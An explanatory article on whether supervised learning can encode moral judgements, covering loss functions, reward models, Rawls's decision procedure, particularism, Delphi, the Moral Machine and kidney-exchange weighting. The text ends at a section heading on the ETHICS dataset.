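# Whether learned models can encode ethical judgements, and what statistical learning methods can guarantee

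## What is supervised learning, and how does a moral judgement become training data?

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm fits a model to examples labelled with the desired answers. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which the algorithm changes until the function's outputs match the answers in the examples as closely as possible. Spam filters and programs that read handwriting are familiar examples. Since the 2000s researchers have also applied the method to moral judgements. For instance, a person reads a description of an action and marks it "wrong", or reads two replies to a question and marks the better one. Such data now help train the language models behind widely used chat assistants. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether a model fitted to these data encodes ethical judgements or only predicts what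 people say, and over how much learning theory, testing or mathematical proof can guarantee about its behaviour. Both disputes depend on what the method optimises and the assumptions it relies on.

### Examples, labels and loss

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009), a standard textbook, treats supervised learning as predicting outputs from inputs. The outputs in its chapter *Overview of Supervised Learning* include tomorrow's ozone level and the species of an iris. The inputs are features, or recorded properties of a case. The answer attached to each training case is its label.

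*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to learn which papayas are tasty. The newcomer buys a few, notes the colour and softness of each, and tastes them. Each tasted papaya is a training example with two features, colour and softness, and a label, "tasty" or "not tasty". The aim is to learn a rule that predicts whether untasted papayas are tasty, and performance on such new cases is called generalisation.

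Some mathematics makes this precise. Cases turn up with certain probabilities, which together form a distribution, D. The learner does not know D and sees only a sample of m examples. A loss ℓ is a number that says how bad one prediction is. The simplest is zero-one loss, which charges 0 for a prediction that matches the label and 1 for any other. For numerical labels, such as a baby's birth weight, the usual choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. The quantity that matters for a prediction rule h is its expected loss, the average over all the cases it may meet:

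L_D(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], where z is an example drawn at random from D.

Nobody can compute this without knowing D. Anyone can compute the average loss on the sample:

L_S(h) = (1/m) × [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, z_m)].

Training therefore means searching for a rule that makes the second number small, in the hope that the first is small too.

That hope fails if the search is unrestricted. Consider a rule that stores every papaya in the sample with its label and labels all others "not tasty". Its average loss on the sample is zero. But in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example, where half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, the rule is wrong about half of the papayas in the market. This failure is called overfitting. The usual remedy is to fix a hypothesis class, the set of functions the method may choose from, before looking at the data. For papayas, the class might contain only rules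 of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two".

Any such restriction builds in a prior belief about the world, and some restriction is unavoidable. The same source compares this with animal learning. Rats readily connect a food with later nausea, but in experiments by the psychologist John Garcia they did not learn to avoid a food followed by an electric shock. B. F. Skinner's pigeons had no such restriction. They were fed at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and they kept repeating whatever they happened to be doing when food first arrived. A narrow hypothesis class protects against the pigeons' mistake, but it excludes the best rule if the prior belief is wrong.

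Training picks the rule that performs best on the sample, so the rule's average loss there tends to be lower than its expected loss on new cases. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples aside and measure the loss on those. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for certifying machine-learning products, describes a test set that the developer has not even seen while building the model. It also states that this practice assumes training data and future data come from the same unchanging process, with each case independent of the others. If that assumption holds, the average loss on the held-out examples is a fair estimate of expected loss, and learning theory bounds how far a sample average can be from it.

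### Twelve everyday actions

In an invented example, someone labels twelve actions "acceptable" or "wrong" and records two features of each: whether it breaks a promise and whether it responds to an emergency.

| Promise broken? | Emergency? | Labelled "acceptable" | Labelled "wrong" | Fitted probability of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Reading on a train; declining an invitation; buying the last loaf in a shop | Mocking a stranger's coat | 25% |
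| Yes | No | Skipping a jog planned with a colleague | Missing a friend's dinner to watch television; cancelling a pupil's lesson to sleep late; keeping a borrowed bicycle a month too long | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | Missing a friend's dinner to drive a neighbour to hospital; cancelling a pupil's lesson over a burst pipe; leaving a shift early to fetch a sick child | Missing a brother's wedding over a burst pipe | 25% |

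Logistic regression, one of the oldest methods for two-way labels, gives each action a score and turns the score into a probability. Write P = 1 if the action breaks a promise and E = 1 if there is an emergency, and 0 otherwise. Then

score = b₀ + b₁P + b₂E, and probability of "wrong" = 1/(1 + exp(−score)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the score rises. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions of this form, one for each choice of the three weights b₀, b₁ and b₂.

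Zero-one loss is awkward for fitting the weights, because a small change in a weight usually changes no verdict, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. According to Stanford's *Supervised learning*, practitioners usually train on a smoother loss that is easier to minimise. For logistic regression, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave that label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%.

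With all three weights at zero, the model gives every action a 50% probability of being wrong, and the average loss is 0.69. The lowest average loss any model in the class can reach on these twelve examples is 0.56, at b₀ = −1.1, b₁ = 2.2 and b₂ = −2.2. Breaking a promise raises the score by 2.2, and an emergency lowers it by the same amount. The fitted probabilities equal the share of "wrong" labels in each row of the table, because three weights are just enough to match those shares. If an action is classified as wrong when its probability exceeds 50%, the model disagrees with three of the twelve training labels.

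One of the three is the stranger's coat. The model gives it the same 25% as reading on a train, since neither feature records ridicule. A third feature could separate the two, but its weight would depend on a single example. The model also assigns a probability to actions that break no promise and respond to an emergency, such as pushing through a queue to reach a first-aid kit, although the data include no such action. The score is −1.1 − 2.2 = −3.3, which gives about 4%. No label directly supports that figure. It follows from the choice of a model class in which the features' contributions add up. A class that allowed each combination of features its own probability would have left this one undetermined.

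Instead of using hand-picked features, modern systems feed the text itself into a neural network, a function built from many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight. Winter and colleagues describe training as repeated passes through the data, with the weights shifted slightly after each batch of examples in the direction that reduces the loss. The network has far more than three weights, but the objective is still a low average loss against the labels.

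### The best possible predictor

Under zero-one loss, the best rule that a learner could find with unlimited data and computing power, and no restriction on its hypothesis class, is to predict the most probable label for each kind of case. If the rule predicts "wrong" for cases of kind x, the loss is 1 whenever the label is something else, so the expected loss is 1 minus the probability of the label "wrong" given x. The same calculation applies to every other label, so the most probable one gives the smallest expected loss. The chapter *Overview of Supervised Learning* calls this rule the Bayes classifier. With two labels, it returns the majority label for each kind of case.

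If 70% of the labels for some kind of action are "wrong", always answering "wrong" gives an average loss of 0.30. Answering "wrong" at random 70% of the time gives an average loss of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). A model that minimises average loss therefore never outputs the minority's answer, even when the minority is 49%. More data can't reduce the remaining 0.30. Only features that distinguish the cases could reduce it, and only where the labels split because the cases differ rather than because the labellers disagree about the same case.

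The best prediction is different under other losses. Predicting the average of the labels minimizes squared error, and predicting their median minimizes absolute error. Logistic regression uses logarithmic loss, which is minimized by predicting the true share, so the ideal output in the example above would be "70% wrong" instead of a flat verdict. A loss can also penalize some mistakes more than others. If calling a wrong action acceptable carries five times the penalty of the opposite mistake, the best predictor outputs "wrong" whenever the probability of that label exceeds one in six. Choosing the penalties for a moral application is partly a moral decision.

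The theory contains no test of whether the decision was a good one, or of whether the labels are right. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David begin with a "correct" labelling function and later replace it with a probability for each label given the features. In both versions, an error is a mismatch with the label that the data source supplies. This does little harm with papayas, because the person who tasted the fruit is a good authority on whether it was tasty. A labeller is not such a good authority on moral questions. If most labellers in some society had marked "denying women the vote" as acceptable, the predictor with the lowest possible expected loss would return "acceptable", and a held-out test drawn from the same labellers would confirm it.

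Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses the distinction between facts and values to argue that what people do or believe cannot by itself settle what anyone ought to do, since people may be mistaken. He allows that there may be good reasons to train systems on human conduct and intuitions, but argues that the developer must still choose whose conduct counts and whether to leave out people who are manifestly unethical. A low test error is thus evidence that a model agrees with the chosen labels, but a further argument is needed to show that its judgements are right.

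### Preferences in place of verdicts

Many moral questions do not fit the labels "acceptable" and "wrong", and people often find it easier to say which of two options is better. A comparison can serve as a label too. The usual way to model such data bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a score r, and the probability that a person prefers a to b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

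probability that a is preferred to b = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. The higher-scoring option's probability rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. This is the logistic regression curve applied to the difference between two scores instead of a single score. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. If the model scores *a* 1 point higher than *b*, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picks *a* and 1.31 when the labeller picks *b*. A function fitted to comparisons in this way is called a reward model.

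The formula can predict preferences between options that nobody has compared. If a scores 1 higher than b and b scores 1 higher than c, then a scores 2 higher than c, and the model predicts that 88% of people would prefer a to c. This assumes all the options lie on a single scale. The zero point of that scale is arbitrary, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction.

The gap between two replies' scores measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, so a trivial matter on which everyone agrees can produce a far larger gap than a grave one on which they do not. If 95 people in 100 prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, the fitted gap is about 3. If the same people split evenly over two answers to a question about assisted dying, the gap is 0. Labellers who compare chat replies also rarely judge morality on its own. A single click on "better"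 may reflect accuracy, tone, length and moral acceptability together, and the reward model receives only the click.

### How a language model is trained

Present-day language models are trained in several stages, starting with text prediction. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) shows that this fits the standard set-up: the input is a passage with a word hidden, the label is that word, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Chat models do the same with the next word or word fragment, over enormous collections of text, so the labels come from the text itself. In the second stage, developers train the model on example requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals of harmful requests. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, receives a score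 for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more probable. The scores for open-ended conversation typically come from a reward model fitted to comparisons between replies. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can supply them. Some developers have other language models make part of the comparisons, following written principles, and some methods adjust the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the distribution of cases changes during reinforcement learning, unlike in learning from data, because the learner raises its reward by changing which sequences occur. A reward model may therefore end up scoring replies quite unlike any that people compared.

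## Can morality be learned from examples at all?

Training a model on moral verdicts makes sense only if the verdicts on some cases carry information about others. Some philosophers think they do, because people's verdicts rest on principles that careful study of enough cases will reveal. Others think examples can teach right and wrong without any principles. Critics of both views reply that no collection of verdicts, however large, shows what anyone ought to do.

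### Rawls's procedure

The best-known method for getting from cases to principles comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests, and whether rational inquiry can show that it is reasonable. He began by defining competent moral judges as people who have at least average intelligence, know the ordinary facts of life, weigh reasons with an open mind and can imagine other people's interests with sympathy. Only their "considered judgements" count. To make one, a judge must have nothing to gain or lose, have looked into the facts, feel certain, and reach the verdict intuitively, without consciously applying a principle.

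The philosopher then searches for principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdicts, case by case. In supervised learning terms, the considered judgements are labels, and the principles are a hypothesis with zero loss on them. Rawls warned that there is no mechanical method for finding such principles and no certainty that they exist. Besides matching the judgements, he said, the principles should settle cases that had puzzled the judges, and the judges should still accept the principles after open discussion. If a principle conflicts with a considered judgement and people come to feel that the judgement was mistaken, that counts in the principle's favour.

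In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls developed this give-and-take into reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they fit. Someone who believes that promises must always be kept, but approves of missing a promised dinner to drive a neighbour to hospital, will probably amend the principle. But a believer in equal pay for equal work who sees nothing wrong with a particular woman's lower wage for the same job may change the verdict instead.

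In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues present their system as a large-scale version of the 1951 procedure. Delphi is a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements to predict the moral verdicts of people in the United States. The researchers give two reasons for starting from examples. The first is that machines apply abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, as "do not lie" and "do not hurt your loved ones" do when the truth would hurt a relative. The second is that a large collection of other people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values, although they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible. They also accept that crowdworkers share prejudices, which more data of the same kind will not remove. They therefore favour adding top-down principles, as in reflective equilibrium,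 and say that Delphi completes only the bottom-up half.

Delphi's method resembles Rawls's less than this account suggests. Rawls accepted a verdict only after checking the judge and the circumstances, whereas most crowdworkers judge short descriptions of situations they know nothing else about. His procedure also produces principles that people can read and dispute, rather than the billions of weights that training Delphi produces.

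The philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism, because agreement among judges may show only what the judges have in common. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil replies that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that every such procedure has to appeal to consensus at some point. He accepts that different societies might reach conflicting but equally valid sets of judgements, although he thinks this is unlikely.

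Singer drew a more radical conclusion. If people's verdicts on particular cases come from old religious systems and outdated customs, he wrote in 1974, it would be best to forget them and start again from moral axioms as close to self-evident as possible. Lerner and Leslie (2013) describe a milder strategy, which keeps the verdicts but gives intuitions about general principles a special standing. Both proposals need a reason to think that people judge principles more reliably than cases. A 2012 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman counts against the idea that they do. The order in which professional philosophers read a set of moral scenarios changed both their verdicts on the scenarios and the general principles they endorsed afterwards.

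### Particularism

Rawls hoped to find principles behind the verdicts, but moral particularists doubt that there are any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, by Jonathan Dancy, describes a strong version on which there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version allows that some may exist but holds that they are at best aids, and that sound moral judgement does not depend on them.

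Dancy's main argument is that a feature's moral significance depends on the other features of the case. That an action gives someone pleasure usually counts in its favour. If the action is tormenting an animal, the pleasure makes it worse. Logistic regression with one weight per feature cannot represent this, because each feature pushes the score in the same direction in every case. The usual repair is an extra term for the combination. Let J = 1 if the person enjoys the action and C = 1 if the action is cruel, and write

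score for "wrong" = b₀ + b₁J + b₂C + b₃JC.

With b₁ = −1 and b₃ = 2, enjoyment lowers the score by 1 for a harmless action and raises it by 1 for a cruel one. A particularist will answer that this adds only one exception to a rule, and that there will always be more. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, and nobody can list in advance which combinations reverse a reason.

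Moral generalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes them, think morality is best understood in terms of principles. They can point out that people use principles such as "keep your promises" and "do not steal" throughout ordinary moral life. They can also write exceptions into a principle. To handle killing in self-defence, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a generalist replaces "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence", which gives the right verdict. The particularist replies that the verdict is settled by the facts of the case, that the victim was an aggressor and that the killer's own life was at stake, and the principle merely matches that verdict. *Moral Principles as Generics* proposes a middle position, in which "lying is wrong" is, like "ravens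 are black", a real generalisation that holds despite exceptions it doesn't list.

This dispute matters for machine learning because neural networks can capture many interactions between features without anyone writing them down. Dancy suggested in 1999 that such networks might explain how people learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Paul Churchland takes a similar view in *Rules*, comparing moral knowledge to the skill of a pianist or chess master. He argues that no living creature could find the relevant rules among a huge number and apply them in the time that real situations allow.

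A trained network has a finite number of weights, and they determine its verdict on every description it can take in. Whether those weights amount to a set of principles depends on what counts as a principle. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, relies on the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity. A network's weights are not surveyable, so a network that classified moral cases well would not by itself refute particularism. It would not confirm particularism either, because the network's verdicts might still follow a pattern that people could state briefly.

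### A network for killing and letting die

In 2006, Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small neural network that classified cases of killing and letting die. He described the network, which he calls the Moral Case Classifier, more fully in 2013. Every case involves two people, Jack and Jill, and either killing or allowing to die. The description adds motives and consequences from a list of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives the description one phrase at a time through eight input units. Its 24 hidden units combine each new phrase with a stored copy of their previous values, which serves as a memory of the earlier phrases. A single output unit should reach 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

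Guarini compared two ways of training the network. In "straight" training, the target stayed at 0 until the case was complete. In "subcase" training, the network also received a verdict on each partial description. For instance, "Jill kills Jack" could be labelled "impermissible" until the words "in self-defence" changed the verdict. Subcase training was faster whenever both methods worked, and some networks learned only with it.

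In the runs he described in 2013, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases, then examined how the network represented all 326. The values of the 24 hidden units at the end of a case form a point in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which these points varied most, permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly. The network had learned to arrange cases by similarity while learning to classify them, without being told which cases were similar.

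Guarini wanted to use this arrangement to explain moral analogies. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, kidnappers connect a person to a famous violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys for nine months. Thomson compares disconnecting the violinist with ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini trained the network to classify it as permissible to let someone die to escape an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill someone for the same reason. The network placed such a killing in the impermissible region, but Guarini argues that it can still count as closer to the permissible cases if the distance measure accounts for the shape of each cluster. This would help explain how someone who starts with opposite verdicts on the two cases can still be drawn to the analogy.

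Guarini's conclusions favour principles more than Dancy had hoped. In 2006 he granted that a network can classify some cases without consulting any stated principle, but thought that principles best explain how people revise their classifications. If someone notices that two cases received opposite verdicts but differ in only one respect, they have to ask whether that respect matters, and any answer commits them to a general claim. In 2013 he distinguished total standards from contributory ones. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, every killing is wrong, whatever else is true. If it is a contributory standard, it means only that killing always counts against an action, and self-defence may outweigh it. Guarini argues that contributory standards best describe the network's behaviour, provided that a consideration's weight can change from case to case while it always counts in the same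 direction, for or against an action. Dancy denies that this direction is fixed.

The experiment is good evidence that examples can teach a classification without anyone supplying a total rule, but weaker evidence about morality. The network learned from a small vocabulary and from labels that Guarini chose, so if each consideration always counted the same way in those labels, either for or against an action, the network would tend to reproduce that pattern. Subcase training also gives a verdict on "Jill kills Jack" by itself, which comes close to teaching the contributory standard directly.

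### Judging new cases without a general rule

Guarini's network applies a general function to each new case, even if nobody can put that function into words. Harman (2005), in *Moral particularism and transduction*, asks whether a person can reasonably accept a moral judgement without accepting any exceptionless principle, even a tacit one that language could not express. He draws on Vladimir Vapnik's distinction between induction and transduction in statistical learning theory. An inductive method uses labelled examples to choose a function for all possible cases, then applies it to new ones. A transductive method uses the labelled examples together with the particular new cases that need labels, and labels only those cases.

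Inductive and transductive methods can give different answers from the same labelled examples. Suppose someone has called a guest who arrived on time "considerate" and a guest who arrived 100 minutes late "rude". An inductive method that draws the line halfway puts it at 50 minutes. Now suppose the guests still to be judged were 10, 20, 30, 40, 55, 60, 90 and 95 minutes late. A transductive method can use the wide gap between 60 and 90 minutes and draw the line there, so the guests who were 55 and 60 minutes late count as considerate instead of rude. This is the better guess if cases that lie close together usually deserve the same label.

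Harman argues that transduction can be reasonable because it can be more effective than inductive generalisation, and that this carries over to moral judgement. He leaves open whether people actually reason this way, which he considers a difficult empirical question. His argument removes one reason for insisting that every sound moral judgement rests on a rule.

Transduction has an odd consequence in ethics, however. In the example, the verdict on the guest who was 55 minutes late depends on who else was late and by how much. Most people would expect the verdict on someone's conduct to stay the same whoever else is being judged. Harman's argument also measures effectiveness by agreement with the correct labels, so it assumes that correct labels exist and that the examples have them. The argument gives only limited support to systems such as Delphi, because their developers fit one function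 before the new cases arrive.

### From what people value to what is right

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson object to learning morality from observation at a more basic level. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, and Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, turn the distinction between facts and values, which Gabriel also uses, into an argument with four steps:

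1. "Values" can mean what people in fact prefer or approve of, or it can mean ethical principles that someone can justify.
2. Observing people's behaviour and verdicts establishes facts about values only in the sense of what people prefer or approve of.
3. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, that is, one about what is right or what anyone ought to do.
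4. Learning from observation alone therefore cannot yield ethical principles.

The third step is the is-ought gap, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. The paper calls ignoring this gap the naturalistic fallacy and gives the example of inferring "dishonesty is ethical" from "few people are honest". The conclusion contains an ethical claim that the premise does not, so the argument would be invalid even if the conclusion were true.

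A defender of learning from data can make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values. Kim and colleagues call this premise unacceptable on its face, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Selecting better data means making the ethical choice that Gabriel described. An experimental robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians, and the result was good because the pedestrians behaved well. It might have learned to jostle if it had observed pedestrians on a crowded New York pavement. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, repeated their racist and misogynistic language until the company shut it down.

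The same difficulty arises with the Moral Machine, a website that has collected more than 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Its designers left race and ethnicity out of the scenarios. Kim and colleagues argue that this made the data a less accurate record of people's values, because it omitted widespread prejudice, and that the remaining preferences still weren't ethically scrutinized. In 2021 they added that it would be circular to use the trained system to produce the principles for judging its own training data.

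### Description, trust and metaethics

One way to avoid the fallacy is to claim only that a model summarises a culture's preferences, which the 2019 paper itself accepts is not fallacious. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, and they released its training data without endorsing the judgements in it. A social scientist can legitimately use such a model to study attitudes.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to an earlier preprint about Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) doubt that the system can remain descriptive. A survey might report that 80% of respondents called an action wrong, whereas Delphi answers "it's wrong", which is a moral judgement about a case that perhaps no respondent ever saw. Talat and colleagues argue that producing such judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever the developers intend. An easy partial remedy is to output the predicted share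 of respondents who would call the action wrong. But a developer who wants the model to guide another system's conduct still needs a reason to act on the respondents' views, and Kim and colleagues are asking for that reason.

Another reply is that people also learn morality from verdicts. Parents praise and scold children long before they explain why, and few people conclude that the children's moral beliefs are worthless. Kim and colleagues accept that rewarding good behaviour can teach both machines and children. But they distinguish teaching from justification, and say that such training does not amount to genuine ethical reasoning.

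The reply is stronger if the labels count as moral testimony rather than as data about the labellers. "Many people think lying is wrong" is a descriptive statement, but "lying is wrong" is a normative one. Someone who accepts a labeller's verdicts on trust already has normative premises, so reaching a verdict on a similar case doesn't require moving from descriptive claims to normative ones. The inference is still not deductively valid, but neither is the inference from tasted papayas to untasted ones. The labellers may not deserve this trust, however. The 2021 paper points to unconscious prejudice, favouritism towards one's own group and a tendency to overlook misconduct that brings benefits, and cites evidence that professional ethicists are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people. It concludes that good data can be told from bad only by using independently justified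 principles. That may go too far, because people can also detect prejudice by comparing cases, for example when a manager rates the same application lower under a different name. The comparison requires the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, but not a complete ethical theory.

Some views in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true, narrow or close the gap between what people judge to be right and what is right. If "wrong" means "disapproved of in this society", a good survey reveals what is wrong there. Few philosophers want to accept the implication that a reformer who opposes the majority is always mistaken. A more plausible view makes morality depend on what people would approve of if they were well informed and unbiased. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) recommends asking what the public would say if it were not misinformed, forgetful, confused,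 emotional or biased. It credits the method to Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice, who applied it to capital punishment. On this view, people's recorded judgements are evidence of what they would judge once such errors were corrected, but someone still has to decide what counts as a correction.

Other philosophers hold that moral properties are natural properties, which people discover roughly as chemists discovered what water is. On this view observation can bear on ethics, but people's verdicts matter only if they track those properties. W. D. Ross thought instead that moral properties are not natural, and that the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson followed him when they trained a program on ethicists' verdicts. Kim and colleagues count this among the better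 attempts to avoid the fallacy, but object that non-natural properties are mysterious and that experts often disagree. Of these metaethical views, only the simple one that identifies right and wrong with local approval makes an unfiltered sample of opinion enough to learn morality from.

### Averages and arguments

Talat and colleagues also object to how training handles disagreement. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the correct figure. An ox has one weight, which anyone can check on a scale. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat moral judgements like guesses at a weight. They point out that discrimination against Roma people has majority support in some parts of Europe, and that a model trained on verdicts from those places could inherit it.

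Learning morality from examples need not be a category error, since many philosophers believe that moral questions have right answers. Even if they do, combining many people's judgements improves accuracy only under certain conditions. If 101 labellers err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A shared prejudice puts labellers in the second case, where adding more of them makes the result worse.

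Talat and colleagues' deeper concern is with how moral views change. Americans once widely accepted slavery and, much later, hostility to gay people, and those views lost ground because some people argued against them. A model trained on the moral judgements of one period learns the majority's views and gives dissenters no way to contest them. Talat and colleagues compare this to populism without democracy. They add that nobody is accountable for the model's new judgements, since the crowdworkers have no control over them and the model cannot be responsible.

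Developers can retrain a model when opinion shifts, but it will then follow the debate without contributing to it. The objection has less force where people mostly agree. Hardly anyone defends helping a friend spread false news, so predicting the common verdict there silences no serious opponent. Predictions can also help people argue, for instance by showing them that they judge two similar cases differently. That use leaves the decision to the people arguing, so it does not support a system that decides for them.

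### Adding principles to the data

Kim and colleagues propose to divide the work between principles and observation. In their scheme, an ethical principle generates a "test proposition" about each planned action, and observation establishes whether the proposition is true. One of their three principles comes from Immanuel Kant's ethics and asks whether everybody could act on the same reasons. Let C(a) stand for an agent's reasons and A(a) for the action. The plan "if C, then A" passes only if

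◇ₐ P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means that the agent can rationally believe what follows. To pass the test, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could follow the plan while the agent's own reasons still hold and the agent still acts on them. Someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails the test. If everyone stole under those conditions, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it.

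The paper applies the same test to an ambulance whose driver uses the siren whenever it would shorten the trip, emergency or not. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and using one would no longer shorten the trip. Machine learning can help to answer the factual question of whether drivers would react this way. People's attitudes can also be relevant facts under the paper's other principles, maximising utility and respecting autonomy. For example, pulling into moving traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it but may be fine where everybody makes allowances. A survey of drivers therefore affects the ethical verdict but does not justify it.

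The scheme respects the is-ought gap, but its principles need a defence of their own, which the authors deliberately leave to other works. A particularist would reject the principles because they are rules without exceptions, although the 2021 paper replies that even particularists accept that people use rules in moral reasoning. The verdict can also depend on how the plan is described. A thief whose stated reasons apply only to one shop on one day might pass the test, so the authors require the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. This can be checked only if a system represents its reasons explicitly, and the authors conclude that the part of an AI system that makes ethical decisions must consist of coded rules.

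The Andersons' program had combined the two sources in the opposite order, inferring a general principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Their project site, Machine Ethics, describes a further step in which a system uses the principle to choose an action and to defend the choice. Anyone who disagrees can then argue with a stated principle, which meets part of Talat and colleagues' complaint. But stating the principle does not answer Kim and colleagues, who ask why anyone should trust the ethicists' verdicts.

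## How well do trained models predict people's moral judgements?

Researchers can measure how accurately a model predicts people's moral verdicts, even though philosophers dispute what those verdicts can justify. They have tested models on choices about self-driving cars and kidney patients, and on a very large number of descriptions of everyday conduct. Delphi, the best-known system, scores about 93% on everyday conduct, but that figure depends heavily on who supplied the labels, which cases the test contained and what counted as a match between the model's answer and the label.

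### Choices about self-driving cars

The Moral Machine website shows visitors a self-driving car that cannot stop in time and asks which of two groups it should spare. The groups differ in features such as their size and their members' ages. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts that Edmond Awad, one of the survey's authors, called its purpose purely descriptive. Yet he and two of his co-authors helped write a proposal, led by Ritesh Noothigattu, to use the answers to automate decisions where there is no agreement on the correct principles.

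The proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), starts by fitting a separate model to each respondent. Voter i has a list of weights βᵢ, one for each feature of an outcome, and the probability that this voter prefers outcome x to outcome y is

Φ(βᵢ · (x − y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. The system then averages the weights over all voters. In a new dilemma it chooses the outcome with the highest score under the average weights, as if it had held an election among the people it learned from.

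Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from a majority vote. In an invented example, outcomes x and y differ only in that x has one more unit of some feature. Two voters give the feature a weight of 1, and a third gives it a weight of −4. The first two each prefer x 84% of the time, and the third almost never does, so x would win a majority vote about 71% of the time. But the average weight is −0.67, so the system chooses y. The third voter prevails because their answers are more consistent, which need not reflect stronger conviction or a better argument.

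Another team, led by Richard Kim, fitted a model to the same survey, assuming that respondents decide as utilitarians do. The team used Bayesian statistics to infer how much value respondents implicitly place on each characteristic of the potential victims. The critics of learning ethics from observation, led by a different Kim, reply that a number fitted to someone's choices is a "utility" only in the sense that it represents a preference. Classical utilitarianism requires people to maximise total expected utility, and a respondent who spares the younger pedestrian may not have estimated that total.

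Researchers in machine ethics also use dilemmas as tests, and according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, scoring a system's answers to dilemmas is the most popular way to evaluate whether it behaves ethically. If the answers counted as correct come from the Moral Machine website, a high score means that the system usually gives the same answer as most of the site's visitors.

### Weights for kidney patients

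Rachel Freedman and colleagues applied a similar method to kidney exchanges. Many patients have a willing but incompatible donor, and an exchange finds groups of these patients who can swap donors. The usual algorithm maximizes the number of transplants, but several sets of swaps may tie. The researchers asked members of the public to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, and used the answers to break these ties.

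They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the choices. If each patient's score r is turned into a weight w = exp(r), the formula becomes

probability that a is preferred to b = w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)).

A patient with a weight of 1 would therefore be chosen over a patient with a weight of 0.1 about 91% of the time. The algorithm still maximises the number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the greatest total weight. This limits the influence of public opinion, because the weights affect who receives a kidney but never reduce the number of people who do. The survey measured how often people favoured one patient over another. When the algorithm compares tied sets, however, one patient with a weight of 1 counts as much as ten patients with a weight of 0.1, a trade-off that survey participants were never asked about. Later studies found that people sometimes change their answer when they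 see the same kidney choice again.

### The ETHICS dataset

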